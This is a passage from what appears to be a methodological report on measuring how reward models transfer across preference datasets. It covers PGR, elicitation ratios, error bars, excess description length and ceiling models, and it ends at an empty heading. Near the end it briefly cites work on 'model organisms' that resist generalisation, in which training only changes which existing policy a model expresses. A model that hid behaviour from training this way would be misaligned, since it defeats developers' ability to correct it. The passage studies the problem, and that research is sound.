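where all three are accuracies on the same test data. As Guo and Yang (2024) explain in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, a PGR of 1 means that the student has reached the ceiling, and a PGR of 0 means that it is no better than its teacher.

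In Le and colleagues' experiments, the small Qwen teacher scored 71.05% on Anthropic Helpful after training on that dataset. The large Qwen model trained on the same original labels scored 71.31%, so the ceiling was only 0.26 points above the teacher. The student trained on the teacher's labels scored 71.50%, a gain of 0.45 points over the teacher, which gives a PGR of 173%. The ANCHOR student scored 73.80%, a gain of 2.75 points, which gives a PGR of over 1,000%.

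These percentages are almost meaningless because the denominator is so uncertain. Across three seeds, the teacher's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.65 points and the ceiling model's 0.72. The difference between their averages therefore has a standard error of about 0.56 points from the seeds alone, which is twice the difference. If the ceiling model had scored 71.01%, the same student would have had a PGR of −1,125%. Le and colleagues warn that the score can become extreme when the gap is small, and they report it only for comparison with earlier work.

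Guo and Yang found similar problems when they used Mistral-7B to teach Llama3-8B. On Hellaswag, a test of everyday reasoning, the teacher scored 89.4% and the ceiling model 89.1%, so they marked PGR as invalid. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the ceiling model scored one point above the teacher and the student scored 2.4 points below the teacher, which gave a PGR of −2.43.

A PGR slightly above 100% also needs converting back into points. Shi and colleagues report a PGR of 120.5% on GSM8K for a student that scored 81.50%. Their other figures imply that the teacher scored about 74.8% and the ceiling model about 80.4%, so the student scored about 1.1 points above the ceiling. The test has 1,319 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.1 points at this accuracy, so the student may have only matched its ceiling.

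The chance-corrected ratio has the same weakness when T is close to 50%. With T at 55%, a change in S from 53% to 54% raises the ratio from 0.6 to 0.8. A reasonable rule is to report a ratio only if its denominator is at least four times its standard error. With 1,000 test pairs, a ceiling of 55% has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the denominator of 5 points is too small. The developer should then report the gap in points and collect more test pairs or find cleaner labels.

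### Error bars

The standard error of any of these ratios comes from the same approximation. For a ratio R = A / B, let σ(A) and σ(B) be the standard errors of A and B, and cov(A, B) the covariance between their errors. Then

SE(R) ≈ (1/|B|) × √(σ(A)² + R²σ(B)² − 2R·cov(A, B)).

In the example, the 2,332 test pairs give standard errors of

σ(S) = √(0.6098 × 0.3902 / 2,332) = 0.0101 and σ(T) = √(0.7264 × 0.2736 / 2,332) = 0.0092.

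If the developer ignores the covariance, the elicitation ratio has a standard error of

√(0.0101² + 0.84² × 0.0092²) / 0.7264 = 0.018.

For the chance-corrected ratio, R is 0.485 and the denominator is only 0.2264, which gives a standard error of 0.049 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.58. The 95% interval for the elicitation ratio is roughly 0.81 to 0.87.

The standard error of the chance-corrected score is nearly three times that of the elicitation ratio, mostly because the two scales differ. Random guessing and the ceiling are 0.31 apart on the elicitation scale and 1 apart on the chance-corrected scale. Relative to these distances, the two standard errors are similar.

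Ignoring the covariance usually makes the standard errors too large, because the two models' mistakes on the shared test pairs are correlated. If, as before, exactly one of the two models is right on 700 of the 2,332 pairs, including the covariance lowers the standard error of the gap from 1.37 points to 1.11, and the standard errors of the ratios to about 0.014 and 0.042.

Training adds further noise. In the example, the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.77 points for S and 0.59 for T, which gives their averages standard errors of 0.44 and 0.34 points. These errors are independent of the test-set error, so their squares add, and the standard error of the gap rises only from 1.37 to 1.48 points. With a larger test set or a less stable tuning method, the seeds could add more error than the test pairs.

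Paired resampling, also known as the paired bootstrap, accounts for the covariance without a formula:

1. For every test pair, the developer records whether the source-tuned model, the ceiling model and the untuned model each chose correctly, separately for every seed.
2. The developer draws 2,332 pairs at random from the test set, with replacement, so that some pairs appear several times and others not at all. The results of all three models on a pair stay together.
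3. For each tuned model, the developer also draws as many seeds as it had, again with replacement, and averages their results.
4. The developer computes S, T, Z and every score of interest from this sample.
5. After repeating the draw several thousand times, the developer sorts the values of each score and takes the middle 95% as its interval.

If the test set contains several pairs for the same prompt, the developer should resample prompts instead of pairs and keep all the pairs of each prompt. Otherwise the intervals will be too narrow. If T comes from a cleaned reference set with different pairs, the pairs can't be matched, so the developer has to resample the two test sets separately. If the interval for a ratio extends to absurdly high or low values, that is a sign that the denominator is sometimes close to zero.

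With only three seeds, the resampled seeds give a poor idea of how much training varies. More seeds are the only real remedy.

### Reporting and averaging

Every ratio should appear next to the raw S, T and Z, with the source score and the number of test pairs. Readers can then compute whichever score they prefer and see whether a ratio of 0.85 comes from 85% against 100% or from 51% against 60%. For a single target, the gap in points with its interval is the easiest score to interpret. The chance-corrected ratio is more useful for comparing several targets with different ceilings.

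To summarise several shifts, the developer should average the accuracies first and compute the ratio once:

average chance-corrected ratio = (average S − 50%) / (average T − 50%).

Averaging the ratios themselves gives the greatest influence to shifts with small denominators, which are the least reliable. The Qwen students in Le and colleagues that trained on weak labels without a special method are an extreme case. On the test sets of their own six training datasets, their PGRs were as follows:

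| Dataset | Student minus teacher | Ceiling minus teacher | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | −3.06 | 3.49 | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 0.45 | 0.26 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | −0.41 | 0.46 | −89% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 1.48 | 0.92 | 161% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.82 | 0.08 | 1,025% |
| RAIL | −0.51 | 2.67 | −19% |

The students scored on average 0.2 points below their teachers, yet the average of the six percentages is 194%, which would mean they had far surpassed their ceilings. Dividing the average gain by the average gap of 1.3 points instead gives a PGR of −16%. This figure has the right sign, but it is uncertain because 1.3 points is still a small denominator.

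When no denominator is small, averaging the ratios gives nearly the same result as dividing the averages. Over the six Llama shifts between helpfulness datasets, the average of the chance-corrected ratios is 0.68 and the ratio of the averages is 0.69.

Each shift should normally count equally in the average. The test sets in Le and colleagues range from 915 to 2,332 pairs, and weighting by size would make Anthropic Helpful count more than twice as much as HelpSteer3 for reasons unrelated to generalisation. The shifts are also not independent. If the ceiling on Anthropic Helpful is a point too high, the gap is a point too wide for every source tested on it. For the average's interval to reflect this, the developer should draw one sample of each test set per repetition and use it for every shift with that target.

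A source-tuned model sometimes beats its ceiling on one shift. Even in a correctly computed average, that negative gap can offset a real failure on another shift, so the developer should list such cases separately.

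## When target training teaches instead of drawing out

All these scores assume that target training only draws out what the base model had already learned. If it also teaches the model something new, T is too high.

### Why a few hundred pairs usually add little

A preference label marks one of two responses as better, so it carries at most 1 bit of information on average. Labels for 650 pairs carry at most 650 bits, about the size of 81 characters of plain text. That may be enough to specify a short rule, but far too little to teach a language. A model that ranks Spanish responses well after 650 pairs must have learned most of its Spanish in pretraining. The texts of the pairs contain much more information than the labels, but reward-model training does not train the model to predict those texts.

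Clymer and colleagues cite several studies for the view that tuning draws out what a model can already do, and two of these changed the model very little. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and others turned a LLaMA model into a capable assistant with 1,000 examples. In 2021, Lester and others used prompt-tuning, which leaves the network itself unchanged. But Clymer and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Berglund and others as a sign that tuning can teach new facts, and their own results gave them reason to think it can teach skills.

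### A puzzle that tuning can teach

LLaMA-7B, one of the smaller base models in GENIES, reached 99% accuracy on *ranking_logic_hard* after tuning on that dataset. One puzzle in the dataset is to find the second densest of seven materials, A to G, from eight clues. A is the densest, C the third densest, D the fourth densest and G the least dense. E is less dense than B, F is less dense than D, F is denser than G, and A is denser than C.

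The clues leave second, fifth and sixth place for B, E and F. F is less dense than D, which is fourth, so F must be fifth or sixth, and second place goes to B or E. If E were second, B would have to be first, but A is first, so the answer is B. The clues don't determine the order of E and F, but the question doesn't require it.

A model could also find B without working out any order. It could reject every letter whose place a clue gives, then choose the remaining letter that appears most often on the denser side of a comparison and least often on the other. B is on the denser side once and never on the other side, E is the reverse, and F appears once on each. On preference pairs, the first step alone would give 83% accuracy if the wrong answer were equally likely to be any of the other six letters. The wrong answer would be A, C, D or G in four cases out of six, and the model could guess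 in the other two.

Clymer and colleagues thought the LLaMA models did suspiciously well on these puzzles and on the visual puzzles of *raven_matrices*. Simple algorithms can solve both tasks, so tuning could have built a circuit for them. The researchers based this suspicion on the high accuracy and did not look for such a circuit inside the network.

Their results for LLaMA-30B allow a rough estimate of how much the tuning might have taught. They published differential elicitation scores for a model tuned on a mix of general instructions and exam questions, and for random guessing. If the ceilings are close to 100%, as they were on most targets, these scores imply the following accuracies:

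| Target | Untuned model (Z) | Tuned on the source (S) | Ceiling (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ranking_logic* | about 67% | about 71% | near 100% |
| *raven_matrices* | about 78% | about 61% | near 100% |

On the ranking puzzles, most of the gap of about 29 points could come from a skill that the base model never had. The gap on the visual puzzles is larger, about 39 points, but at least 17 of those points are a real failure of transfer, because the untuned model already chose correctly in about 78% of pairs. Z is measured without any training, so when it is higher than S, target training cannot explain the difference between them.

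### Rules and facts

The ranking puzzles are easy to teach because one rule covers all of them, so every training pair is evidence about every test pair. In a history dataset, by contrast, learning when a treaty was signed from one training pair doesn't help with a test pair about who built a canal.

Suppose the base model knows the answers to 70% of the history questions and guesses on the rest, for an accuracy of 85%. Tuning on questions about other facts can't raise this, unless the pairs contain a spurious cue. But if half of the facts in the test set also appear in the training set, the ceiling model can learn those. It then knows 85% of the answers, and T rises to 92.5%. The extra 7.5 points are not evidence of what the source-tuned model could have achieved.

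Even for facts, a correct answer after tuning does not show where the knowledge came from. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) distinguish latent knowledge, meaning biomedical facts that a language model encodes but cannot reliably produce, from facts that its weights scarcely represent. A ceiling should include latent knowledge. One way to look for it is to sample many answers to the same question from the untuned model. If the right answer turns up much more often than other plausible answers, the model probably had some knowledge of the fact before tuning.

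Many targets combine rules and facts. If a fifth of the target pairs are ranking puzzles, and tuning raises accuracy on those from 70% to 99%, T rises by 5.8 points overall. Reporting T separately for each type of question shows where the gain comes from.

### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from its training data that also helps on new data. They call it excess description length (EDL). It uses prequential coding, which measures how well a model predicts each label just before it trains on that label. For a reward model, the calculation has five steps:

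1. Before the model trains on a pair, the developer records the probability p that it gives to the correct label. The cost of the label is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and close to 0 when the model is nearly certain and right.
2. The model trains on the pair, and the developer moves on to the next one. With batches, the developer records the costs of the whole batch before the update.
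3. The developer adds up the costs over the first pass through the data.
4. After training has finished, which may take several more passes, the developer measures the average cost of a label on test pairs.
5. EDL is the total from the first pass minus n times the average test cost, where n is the number of training pairs.

Suppose two people have the same pairs, starting model and training procedure, but only one has the labels. The first-pass total is the number of bits that person would have to send for the other to recover the labels and train an identical model.

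Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 50%, 71% and 84% to the correct labels of four pairs. The losses are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 bits, or 2.75 bits in total. If the final model's average loss on test pairs is 0.25 bits, EDL is 2.75 − 4 × 0.25 = 1.75 bits. With random labels, the loss is about 1 bit per label in both the first pass and the test, so EDL is close to zero however long the model trains.

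Donoway and colleagues use simple mathematical models to show why drawing out and teaching should differ. In one of them, a task consists of K unrelated facts, and each example tests one of them at random. The model is uncertain about facts it has not seen and learns each fact from a single example. If knowing a fact saves Δ bits, the expected EDL per example is

EDL / n = (KΔ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)].

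The table applies this to preference pairs that test 100 facts, with Δ = 1 bit. For comparison, the last two columns describe a base model that already has two rules for judging the pairs, gives each rule equal probability, and needs one pair to identify the correct one.

| Training pairs | Facts: test accuracy | Facts: EDL | Facts: EDL per pair | Choosing a rule: EDL | Choosing a rule: EDL per pair |
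|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.5 bits | 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.10 |
| 50 | 70% | 9 bits | 0.18 | 1 bit | 0.02 |
| 100 | 82% | 26 bits | 0.26 | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| 179 | 92% | 53 bits | 0.30 | 1 bit | 0.006 |
| 400 | 99% | 91 bits | 0.23 | 1 bit | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100 bits | 0.10 | 1 bit | 0.001 |

Both models start at 50% accuracy and end at 100%, but the model that learns facts absorbs 100 times as much information. Its EDL per pair rises until there are about 1.8 training pairs for each fact, then falls because most new pairs repeat facts from earlier pairs. For the model that only chooses a rule, EDL per pair falls from the start.

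Donoway and colleagues expect the same patterns in real models. When tuning draws out an ability, EDL per example should fall steadily as the dataset grows, and total EDL should be small relative to the improvement. When tuning teaches one, EDL per example may rise before it falls, and total EDL should be large.

They also stress that one label can settle more than 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose the base model has eight equally likely rules and only one of them prefers response a. The model then assigns a probability of 1/8 to a, so if a is the better response, the label provides 3 bits and eliminates seven rules. Such surprises are rare. A label with two possible values provides at most 1 bit on average, so finding one of eight equally likely rules takes at least three pairs on average.

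### How far researchers have tested EDL

Donoway and colleagues only preview their experiments, which use arithmetic and reasoning tasks to test Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 14 billion) and a TinyStories model (1 billion). EDL per token fell steadily when the researchers expected training to draw out abilities, and rose at first when they expected it to teach them. With randomly permuted labels, EDL was close to zero.

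In the most direct test, a model first learned a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, before training on the main task. That training then showed the pattern of drawing out instead of teaching, and it required 10 to 100 times less information. This is better evidence than a correlation across tasks, because the task stayed the same and only the model's earlier knowledge changed.

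*Bits That Count* (2026) reports similar patterns for reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It does not list ranking pairs of responses among these tasks, and Donoway and colleagues write that preference optimisation needs further theoretical work. The formula applies unchanged to a reward model, because training one is ordinary classification with two labels, but the patterns might be harder to recognise.

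The new reward head can make EDL harder to interpret. Donoway and colleagues show that learning the answer format can raise EDL early in training and temporarily hide the pattern that indicates teaching. A reward model has no answer format to learn, but its head starts with random weights, so the first pairs partly teach it which direction in the activations corresponds to "better". This adds to EDL early in training even if the base model already represents response quality very well.

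The number of pairs also matters. If the target tests only 20 facts, EDL per pair peaks at about 36 pairs, and a developer whose smallest training set has 100 pairs will see only the fall. With 2,000 facts, the peak comes at about 3,600 pairs, so EDL per pair rises throughout a 650-pair budget. The developer should include some very small training sets and average over several random orders of the data, because the result from any one order is noisy.

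EDL also depends on the training procedure, including the learning rate, so the procedure should stay the same across dataset sizes. It measures any predictive improvement as absorbed information, whether the model has learned a fact or a spurious cue.

### Training very few parameters

Restricting how many parameters tuning can change also limits what it can teach. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained small sets of randomly chosen parameters and compared the results with full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share of the gap recovered followed a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across several task types and model families.

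If tuning 1,000 parameters brings a model most of the way to its full fine-tuned score, the tuning can't have stored much new knowledge in them. For comparison, the LoRA adapters that Alderete and colleagues trained had 8.1 million parameters.

The 100 parameters could still have stored a rule. At 16 bits each, they can hold 1,600 bits, more than twice what the labels of 650 preference pairs can carry. A result with very few parameters is therefore good evidence that training didn't teach the model a language, but weak evidence that it didn't teach a shortcut for ranking puzzles.

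Donoway and colleagues also use the number of trained parameters to separate drawing out from teaching. In their previewed experiments, small adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once EDL per trained parameter passed a threshold, which was roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits for drawing out and more than 1 bit for teaching. A typical ceiling model would be far below both thresholds. If 650 pairs provide 650 bits and the adapter has 8.1 million parameters, EDL is 0.00008 bits per parameter. To reach even 0.01, the developer could train no more than 65,000 parameters.

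### Base models that start at chance

A base model that scores at chance before tuning may still have relevant knowledge. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied this with checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tested each checkpoint with a few examples in the prompt and again after tuning all its weights on the task. The main tasks were MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (maths problems).

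They measured the strength of a checkpoint by its pretraining loss L, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. Weak checkpoints stayed near chance, and accuracy began to rise only when L fell below a threshold E:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where A is the slope and B is the accuracy of the weak checkpoints. Tuning moved the threshold towards weaker models, so some checkpoints that scored at chance with a prompt did clearly better after tuning. More tuning data moved it further. Models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss behaved alike.

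The weakest checkpoints barely improved even with the full tuning set, which supports the view that tuning mostly draws out what pretraining put there. But the position of the threshold doesn't show why extra data helps. A larger tuning set may reach knowledge that a weak checkpoint represents only faintly, or it may teach parts of the skill that the checkpoint lacks.

Tuning also raised B, the score of checkpoints too weak to do the task. Snell and colleagues believe this rise came largely from trivial features of the tuning data. Tuning on preference data could similarly raise a reward model's score by teaching it to use response length. A ceiling of 56% where chance is 50% may therefore reflect no relevant knowledge.

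*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found a similar dependence on the base model. Tuning on only 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, although their validation loss improved. If the 29 solutions had contained the whole skill, the smaller models should probably have gained more. But they may also have been less able to learn from the solutions, so the comparison doesn't fully separate missing knowledge from limited capacity.

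### Adding a few target examples to the source data

Clymer and colleagues mixed target examples into the source set, at 1%, 5%, 10% or 35% of the mixture. This looks like a direct test of whether target training draws out knowledge the model already has. If a handful of target examples is enough to greatly change the result, the base model presumably had most of the required knowledge.

This reasoning holds up well on *sycophancy_mimicry*. The model tuned on general instructions and exam questions scored about 42% with no target examples, judging by its published differential elicitation, and six target examples were enough to change that score. Six labels carry at most 6 bits on average, which is enough to choose among 64 equally likely rules but not to supply the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions. The same base model also scored 94.4% on this dataset after tuning only on visual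 puzzles, so it could already distinguish the two types of response without any target labels. The six examples probably changed which response it preferred, although that preference could still rest on a spurious cue.

The length shift, from *alpaca_short* to *alpaca_long*, gave the opposite result. The model still failed when 10% of the mixture came from the target. Clymer and colleagues also list *alpaca_long* among the targets where six examples made a large difference, but in their detailed account they treat this shift as the exception.

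The result with those 65 examples is unlikely to mean that the model had to learn something new to prefer the longer responses and had too few examples to do so. Without any target examples, the LoRA-tuned model picked the better response in close to 0% of the target pairs, while Mass Mean Shift, trained on the same source data, picked it in roughly 61%. The frozen network therefore contained at least some information that the LoRA-tuned model was not using.

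Memorisation, which Clymer and colleagues suspect, is a better explanation, because always preferring the shorter response is right on 585 of the 650 training pairs. Always preferring the better response would be right on all 650, but the model had already learned a rule that worked on nearly all of them. The number of target examples needed in a mixture therefore depends on both what the base model knows and how strongly the source data support a competing rule. To find out whether target training teaches the model something new or draws out what it already knows, the developer should measure how well it learns from target data alone.

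### Checks for teaching

The learning curve that shows how many target pairs are enough can also help detect teaching, if it starts at about 10 pairs and the developer records EDL as well as accuracy. If the model trained on 30 pairs scores within a point or two of the one trained on 650, it had little opportunity to learn facts from the target pairs. The score at 30 pairs is then a safer ceiling, and the developer loses almost nothing by using it.

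A curve that climbs slowly is harder to interpret, because the model may be learning new facts or noisy labels may be slowing it down. A slow climb is therefore better evidence of teaching on clear-cut pairs like those in GENIES than on ordinary preference data.

For targets that depend on facts, the training and test pairs should cover different facts. Splitting by prompt is not enough, because two differently worded questions may be about the same treaty. The developer can group the pairs by the person, event or concept they concern and put each group entirely in the training set or the test set. If T falls from 92% to 85% with this split, the 7-point difference probably came from facts in the training pairs.

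For targets that depend on rules, the developer can hold out a variant of the task. A model trained on puzzles about density could be tested on puzzles about height, or on puzzles with a type of clue that never appeared in training. If it fails, it learned something specific to the training puzzles. If it succeeds, it may have learned the general rule in pretraining or from the target pairs, and success alone doesn't show which.

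In GENIES, LLaMA-30B scored 75% on harder visual puzzles after tuning on easy ones, against a ceiling of about 100%. The untuned model scored about 78% by the earlier estimate, so tuning on easy puzzles gave no visible advantage on harder ones. The model gained the last 20 points or so only after training on the harder puzzles, as one would expect if that training taught it a method specific to them.

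A more direct test is to train a weaker base model on the same target pairs and see how close it gets to the original ceiling. An earlier checkpoint of the same model is the best choice, if available, because it has the same architecture and number of parameters but has seen less text. Suppose the final model reaches 94% after target training and a checkpoint from early in pretraining reaches 58%. The target pairs evidently weren't enough on their own, and most of the difference depends on what the model learned later in pretraining. If the early checkpoint instead reaches 92%, either it already had the knowledge or the target pairs taught it. To tell which, the developer can test whether a probe, or tuning on a handful of pairs, draws the ability out of the checkpoint.

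LLaMA-7B reached 99% on the ranking puzzles, which suggests that this target would fail the test, but a model with 7 billion parameters may have learned such logic in pretraining. Training a network with random initial weights would remove that doubt, much as control tasks do for probes, because it could only have learned from the target pairs. If it reached even 80% on the puzzles, T would be poor evidence of what pretraining had contributed. A low score would mean little, because the network would have to learn to read the clues as well as solve the puzzles.

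As a different remedy, Clymer and colleagues suggest that future work tune the ceiling model on a consistent, diverse set of instructions instead of one narrow target. With only a few ranking puzzles among hundreds of other tasks, the model would have less chance to learn a shortcut for them. This would lower the ceiling on tasks that tuning can teach, but it might also miss knowledge that only more practice on the target would draw out.

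## When the ceiling is too low

A trained ceiling, T, is the best score anyone has obtained so far from a base model on the target. Unless spurious cues or newly taught skills have inflated it, T is a lower bound on what the base model can do, because a better learning rate or cleaner labels might raise the score. Developers also use T as an upper bound on transfer, but it is only an estimate of that bound. If T is too low, transfer looks better than it is.

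### The bounding argument

Clymer and colleagues wanted a ceiling that would probably exceed the score of every source-tuned model anyone tests, but by as little as possible. They first defined it as the best target accuracy of any method allowed to use both source and target data, which no source-tuned model can beat.

Suppose a method J reaches 80% on the target after tuning on source data alone. The developer can define another method, J′, which receives both datasets but ignores the target data and runs J on the source data. J′ also reaches 80%. Since the maximum includes J′, the ceiling must be at least 80%. The same reasoning applies to every method already tested. A new method could still beat the current ceiling, but including it in the comparison would raise the ceiling to match.

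The guarantee holds only if J′ is among the candidates. A developer who runs seven methods, each on mixed data that includes the target pairs, could still get a ceiling below 80%, because mixing can lower accuracy. The easiest way to include J′ is to count the source-tuned models' own scores when taking the maximum.

The version that Clymer and colleagues used in practice loses the guarantee in two ways. First, its ceiling model trains only on target data, so J′ has no source data to run on, and no candidate can reproduce what a source-tuned model learned. Second, for some targets, the ceiling is measured on a cleaned reference set, while J is scored on the original pairs. Even with the source data restored, J′ might score 75% on the cleaned pairs and 80% on the original ones. If the ceiling were 76% on the cleaned pairs, it would be lower than J's 80% on the original pairs. The elicitation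 ratio would be 80 / 76 = 1.05, which would mean that the model judged more pairs correctly than it was capable of judging.

This rarely matters in GENIES, because most ceilings there are close to 100%. It matters more for ordinary preference data, where ceilings are often between 70% and 90%.

### Models that beat their ceilings

The clearest sign that a ceiling is too low is another model with the same base that scores higher on the same test. This happened with the Qwen models that Le and colleagues trained on Anthropic Helpful. The ANCHOR student scored 73.80% against a ceiling of 71.31%, even though it trained only on labels from a much smaller teacher. Noise in the test labels can't explain the difference, because both models were scored against the same labels.

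Chance might explain some of the student's 2.49-point lead. With 2,332 test pairs and three seeds per model, the lead has a standard error of about 1.4 points if the two models' errors are independent, and less if they fail on many of the same pairs, which is likely. The lead is therefore probably real.

The table compares each ceiling in the study with the highest score any other large model from the same family reached on that dataset. These other models include students and models trained on a different dataset.

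| Target | Llama ceiling | Best other Llama | Qwen ceiling | Best other Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.34% | 77.60% | 79.23% | 76.07% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.64% | 72.86% | 71.31% | 73.80% |
| UltraFeedback | 77.31% | 77.84% | 77.43% | 77.84% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.54% | 73.41% | 72.72% | 73.28% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.28% | 96.48% | 88.05% | 95.34% |
| RAIL | 91.06% | 90.65% | 91.98% | 89.31% |

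Another model beat the ceiling in eight of the twelve cases. Five of those leads are under a point and could be due to selection bias, since each comes from taking the best of 14 other scores.

Selection bias can't explain the results on PKU-SafeRLHF. The models that beat the ceiling there had trained on RAIL's original labels, and they scored more than 7 points higher, or about six standard errors. Even the one-billion-parameter Llama teacher scored 93.62% after training on RAIL. The ceiling model has eight times as many parameters and trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, yet it scored 4 points lower.

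Hong and colleagues found the same symptom across languages. Their English-tuned Llama model beat the models tuned on translated data by at least 4.3 points in each of four target languages. With Qwen, the advantage of English tuning was at most 4.3 points. Such ceilings can also distort a comparison between base models. Every Qwen model tuned on translated data beat its Llama counterpart, but English tuning generally helped Llama more. A developer who took the target-language scores as ceilings would therefore probably overestimate Qwen's advantage over Llama.

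Wu and colleagues report a related result from tuning language models with reward models. A reward model trained on another language sometimes produced a better language model than one trained on the target language.

A small test set can also make a model appear to reach its ceiling when it has not. Shi and colleagues' student and ceiling models both scored 19.6% on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, so the student seemed to have recovered the whole gap between its teacher and the ceiling. On 5,000 problems, the student scored 17.58% and the ceiling model 20.12%, and the share of the gap recovered fell to 76%. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to the teacher's lower score on the larger set, 9.34% instead of 11.4%. But a lower teacher score increases the share recovered when the student is below its ceiling, so the share must have fallen because the student did worse relative to the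 ceiling.

### How a low ceiling changes the scores

The Qwen model tuned on UltraFeedback's original labels scored 62.99% on Anthropic Helpful. Its transfer looks better against the original ceiling than against the ANCHOR student's score:

| Ceiling used | T | Gap | Elicitation ratio | Chance-corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the original labels | 71.31% | 8.32 points | 0.88 | 0.61 |
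| ANCHOR student | 73.80% | 10.81 points | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Low ceilings can have a larger effect on an average. Models trained on original source labels scored an average of 5.22 points below their ceilings over the 24 transfers that Le and colleagues tested. In all four transfers to PKU-SafeRLHF, the models beat their ceilings by between 3.36 and 7.29 points, which offset real failures on other datasets. Raising the eight beaten ceilings to the best score in the earlier table increases the average gap to 6.85 points. About three quarters of the increase comes from PKU-SafeRLHF.

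### Too few labels, or noisy ones

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, give a simple formula for how the amount of data and the noise in it combine. They study linear regression on the features of a frozen model. If the labels contain random noise with variance σ², the noise adds an expected error of

σ²d / n

to the ceiling model, where d is the number of feature dimensions in use and n the number of labelled examples. With d = 100, the added error is a tenth of the noise variance at 1,000 examples and a hundredth at 10,000. Halving the number of examples does as much harm as doubling the noise variance. Reward models learn from comparisons and usually change their features during training, so the exact formula doesn't carry over, but the trade-off between noise and quantity probably does.

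Dong and colleagues train their ceiling model on every labelled example, including those used to train the teacher. Le and colleagues probably trained theirs only on the student's half of the data. If so, the original labels in the teacher's half influenced the student, through the teacher, but not the ceiling model. Training the ceiling model on both halves would remove this disadvantage.

The teacher's labels may also be easier to learn from because they are probabilities. A close call might get a label of 0.55, while the original label treats one response as simply better. A model trained on the original labels has to fit the annotators' arbitrary choices with the same confidence as their clear ones. Dong and colleagues found indirect support for this in an experiment on estimating people's ages from photographs. When they added random noise to the ages in the training data, students recovered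 more of the gap between teacher and ceiling. This shows that noise can narrow a student's disadvantage, but not that it can make a student beat the ceiling.

Neither explanation fits PKU-SafeRLHF very well. The RAIL-tuned models had less than a third as much training data as the ceiling models, and the software that searched five preference datasets for label errors flagged only 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. The training pairs may differ from the test pairs, or the ceiling models may have overfitted. A developer could investigate by running the RAIL-tuned model on PKU-SafeRLHF's training pairs and reading those where its choice differs from the label. If the model matched 96% of the test labels but only 85% of the training labels, the two sets would probably follow different labelling rules or contain different amounts of noise.

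### Overfitting and untested settings

Le and colleagues used one learning rate, one LoRA rank and three passes through the data for all their models. They tuned only the strength of the ANCHOR penalty, using HelpSteer3's validation data. The students that beat their ceilings therefore often had a protection against overfitting that the ceiling models lacked.

Such protections helped the students. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 1.71 points with no protection, 2.47 with early stopping, 2.69 with a penalty on changes to the weights, and 3.57 with ANCHOR. The penalties might help less with the original labels, which contain fewer errors to overfit. A developer can check by training the ceiling model on the original labels with the same penalty. If it scored 75% on Anthropic Helpful, for example, the ceiling of 71.31% would have been too low because of how the model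 was trained.

Clymer and colleagues searched for a LoRA learning rate only for OpenLLaMA-3B, the smallest of their four base models, and copied the rates for the three LLaMA models from earlier work. A better rate could raise a 99% LLaMA ceiling by at most one percentage point, but a developer who finds a ceiling well below 100% should search for a better rate before drawing conclusions from that ceiling.

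### Distorted features

Full fine-tuning can also damage useful features of the base model. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared it with training only a linear head on frozen features. Full fine-tuning did better on test data similar to the training data but could do worse when the test data differed greatly.

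The new head starts with random weights, so the first updates adjust the features to fit an untrained head. These updates mostly change features that appear in the training examples. Features that appear only in other inputs stay much the same, so the final head does not fit them. Kumar and colleagues proposed training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole model, which improved accuracy both on familiar data and under distribution shift.

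This kind of damage should usually lower S more than T, because a ceiling model is tested on the same kind of data it trained on. It could still lower T when the target training set is small. In LLaMA-30B, 650 pairs can cover at most 650 of the 6,656 dimensions in a layer's activations, so some test pairs may depend on features that training never used. Starting from a fitted head takes little extra work, since the developer may already have one from probing.

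More recent work on reward models also links lost features to poor accuracy. Hong and colleagues gave their reward models the same text in five languages and measured how varied the activations were. The English-tuned model best preserved the base model's variety, while the Korean-tuned model had the most uniform activations. This fits the English-tuned models' higher scores, but flaws in the translated training data could explain both differences.

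Preserving too much of the base model can also lower accuracy. When Le and colleagues made the ANCHOR penalty 100 times stronger than their chosen setting, activations stayed closer to those of the base model, but the Llama student's accuracy on HelpSteer3 fell from 77.60% to 76.61%.

The ceiling would also be low if training did not change the behaviour being measured. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes one way this could happen, in which training changes only which of several existing policies a model expresses.

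### Raising the ceiling

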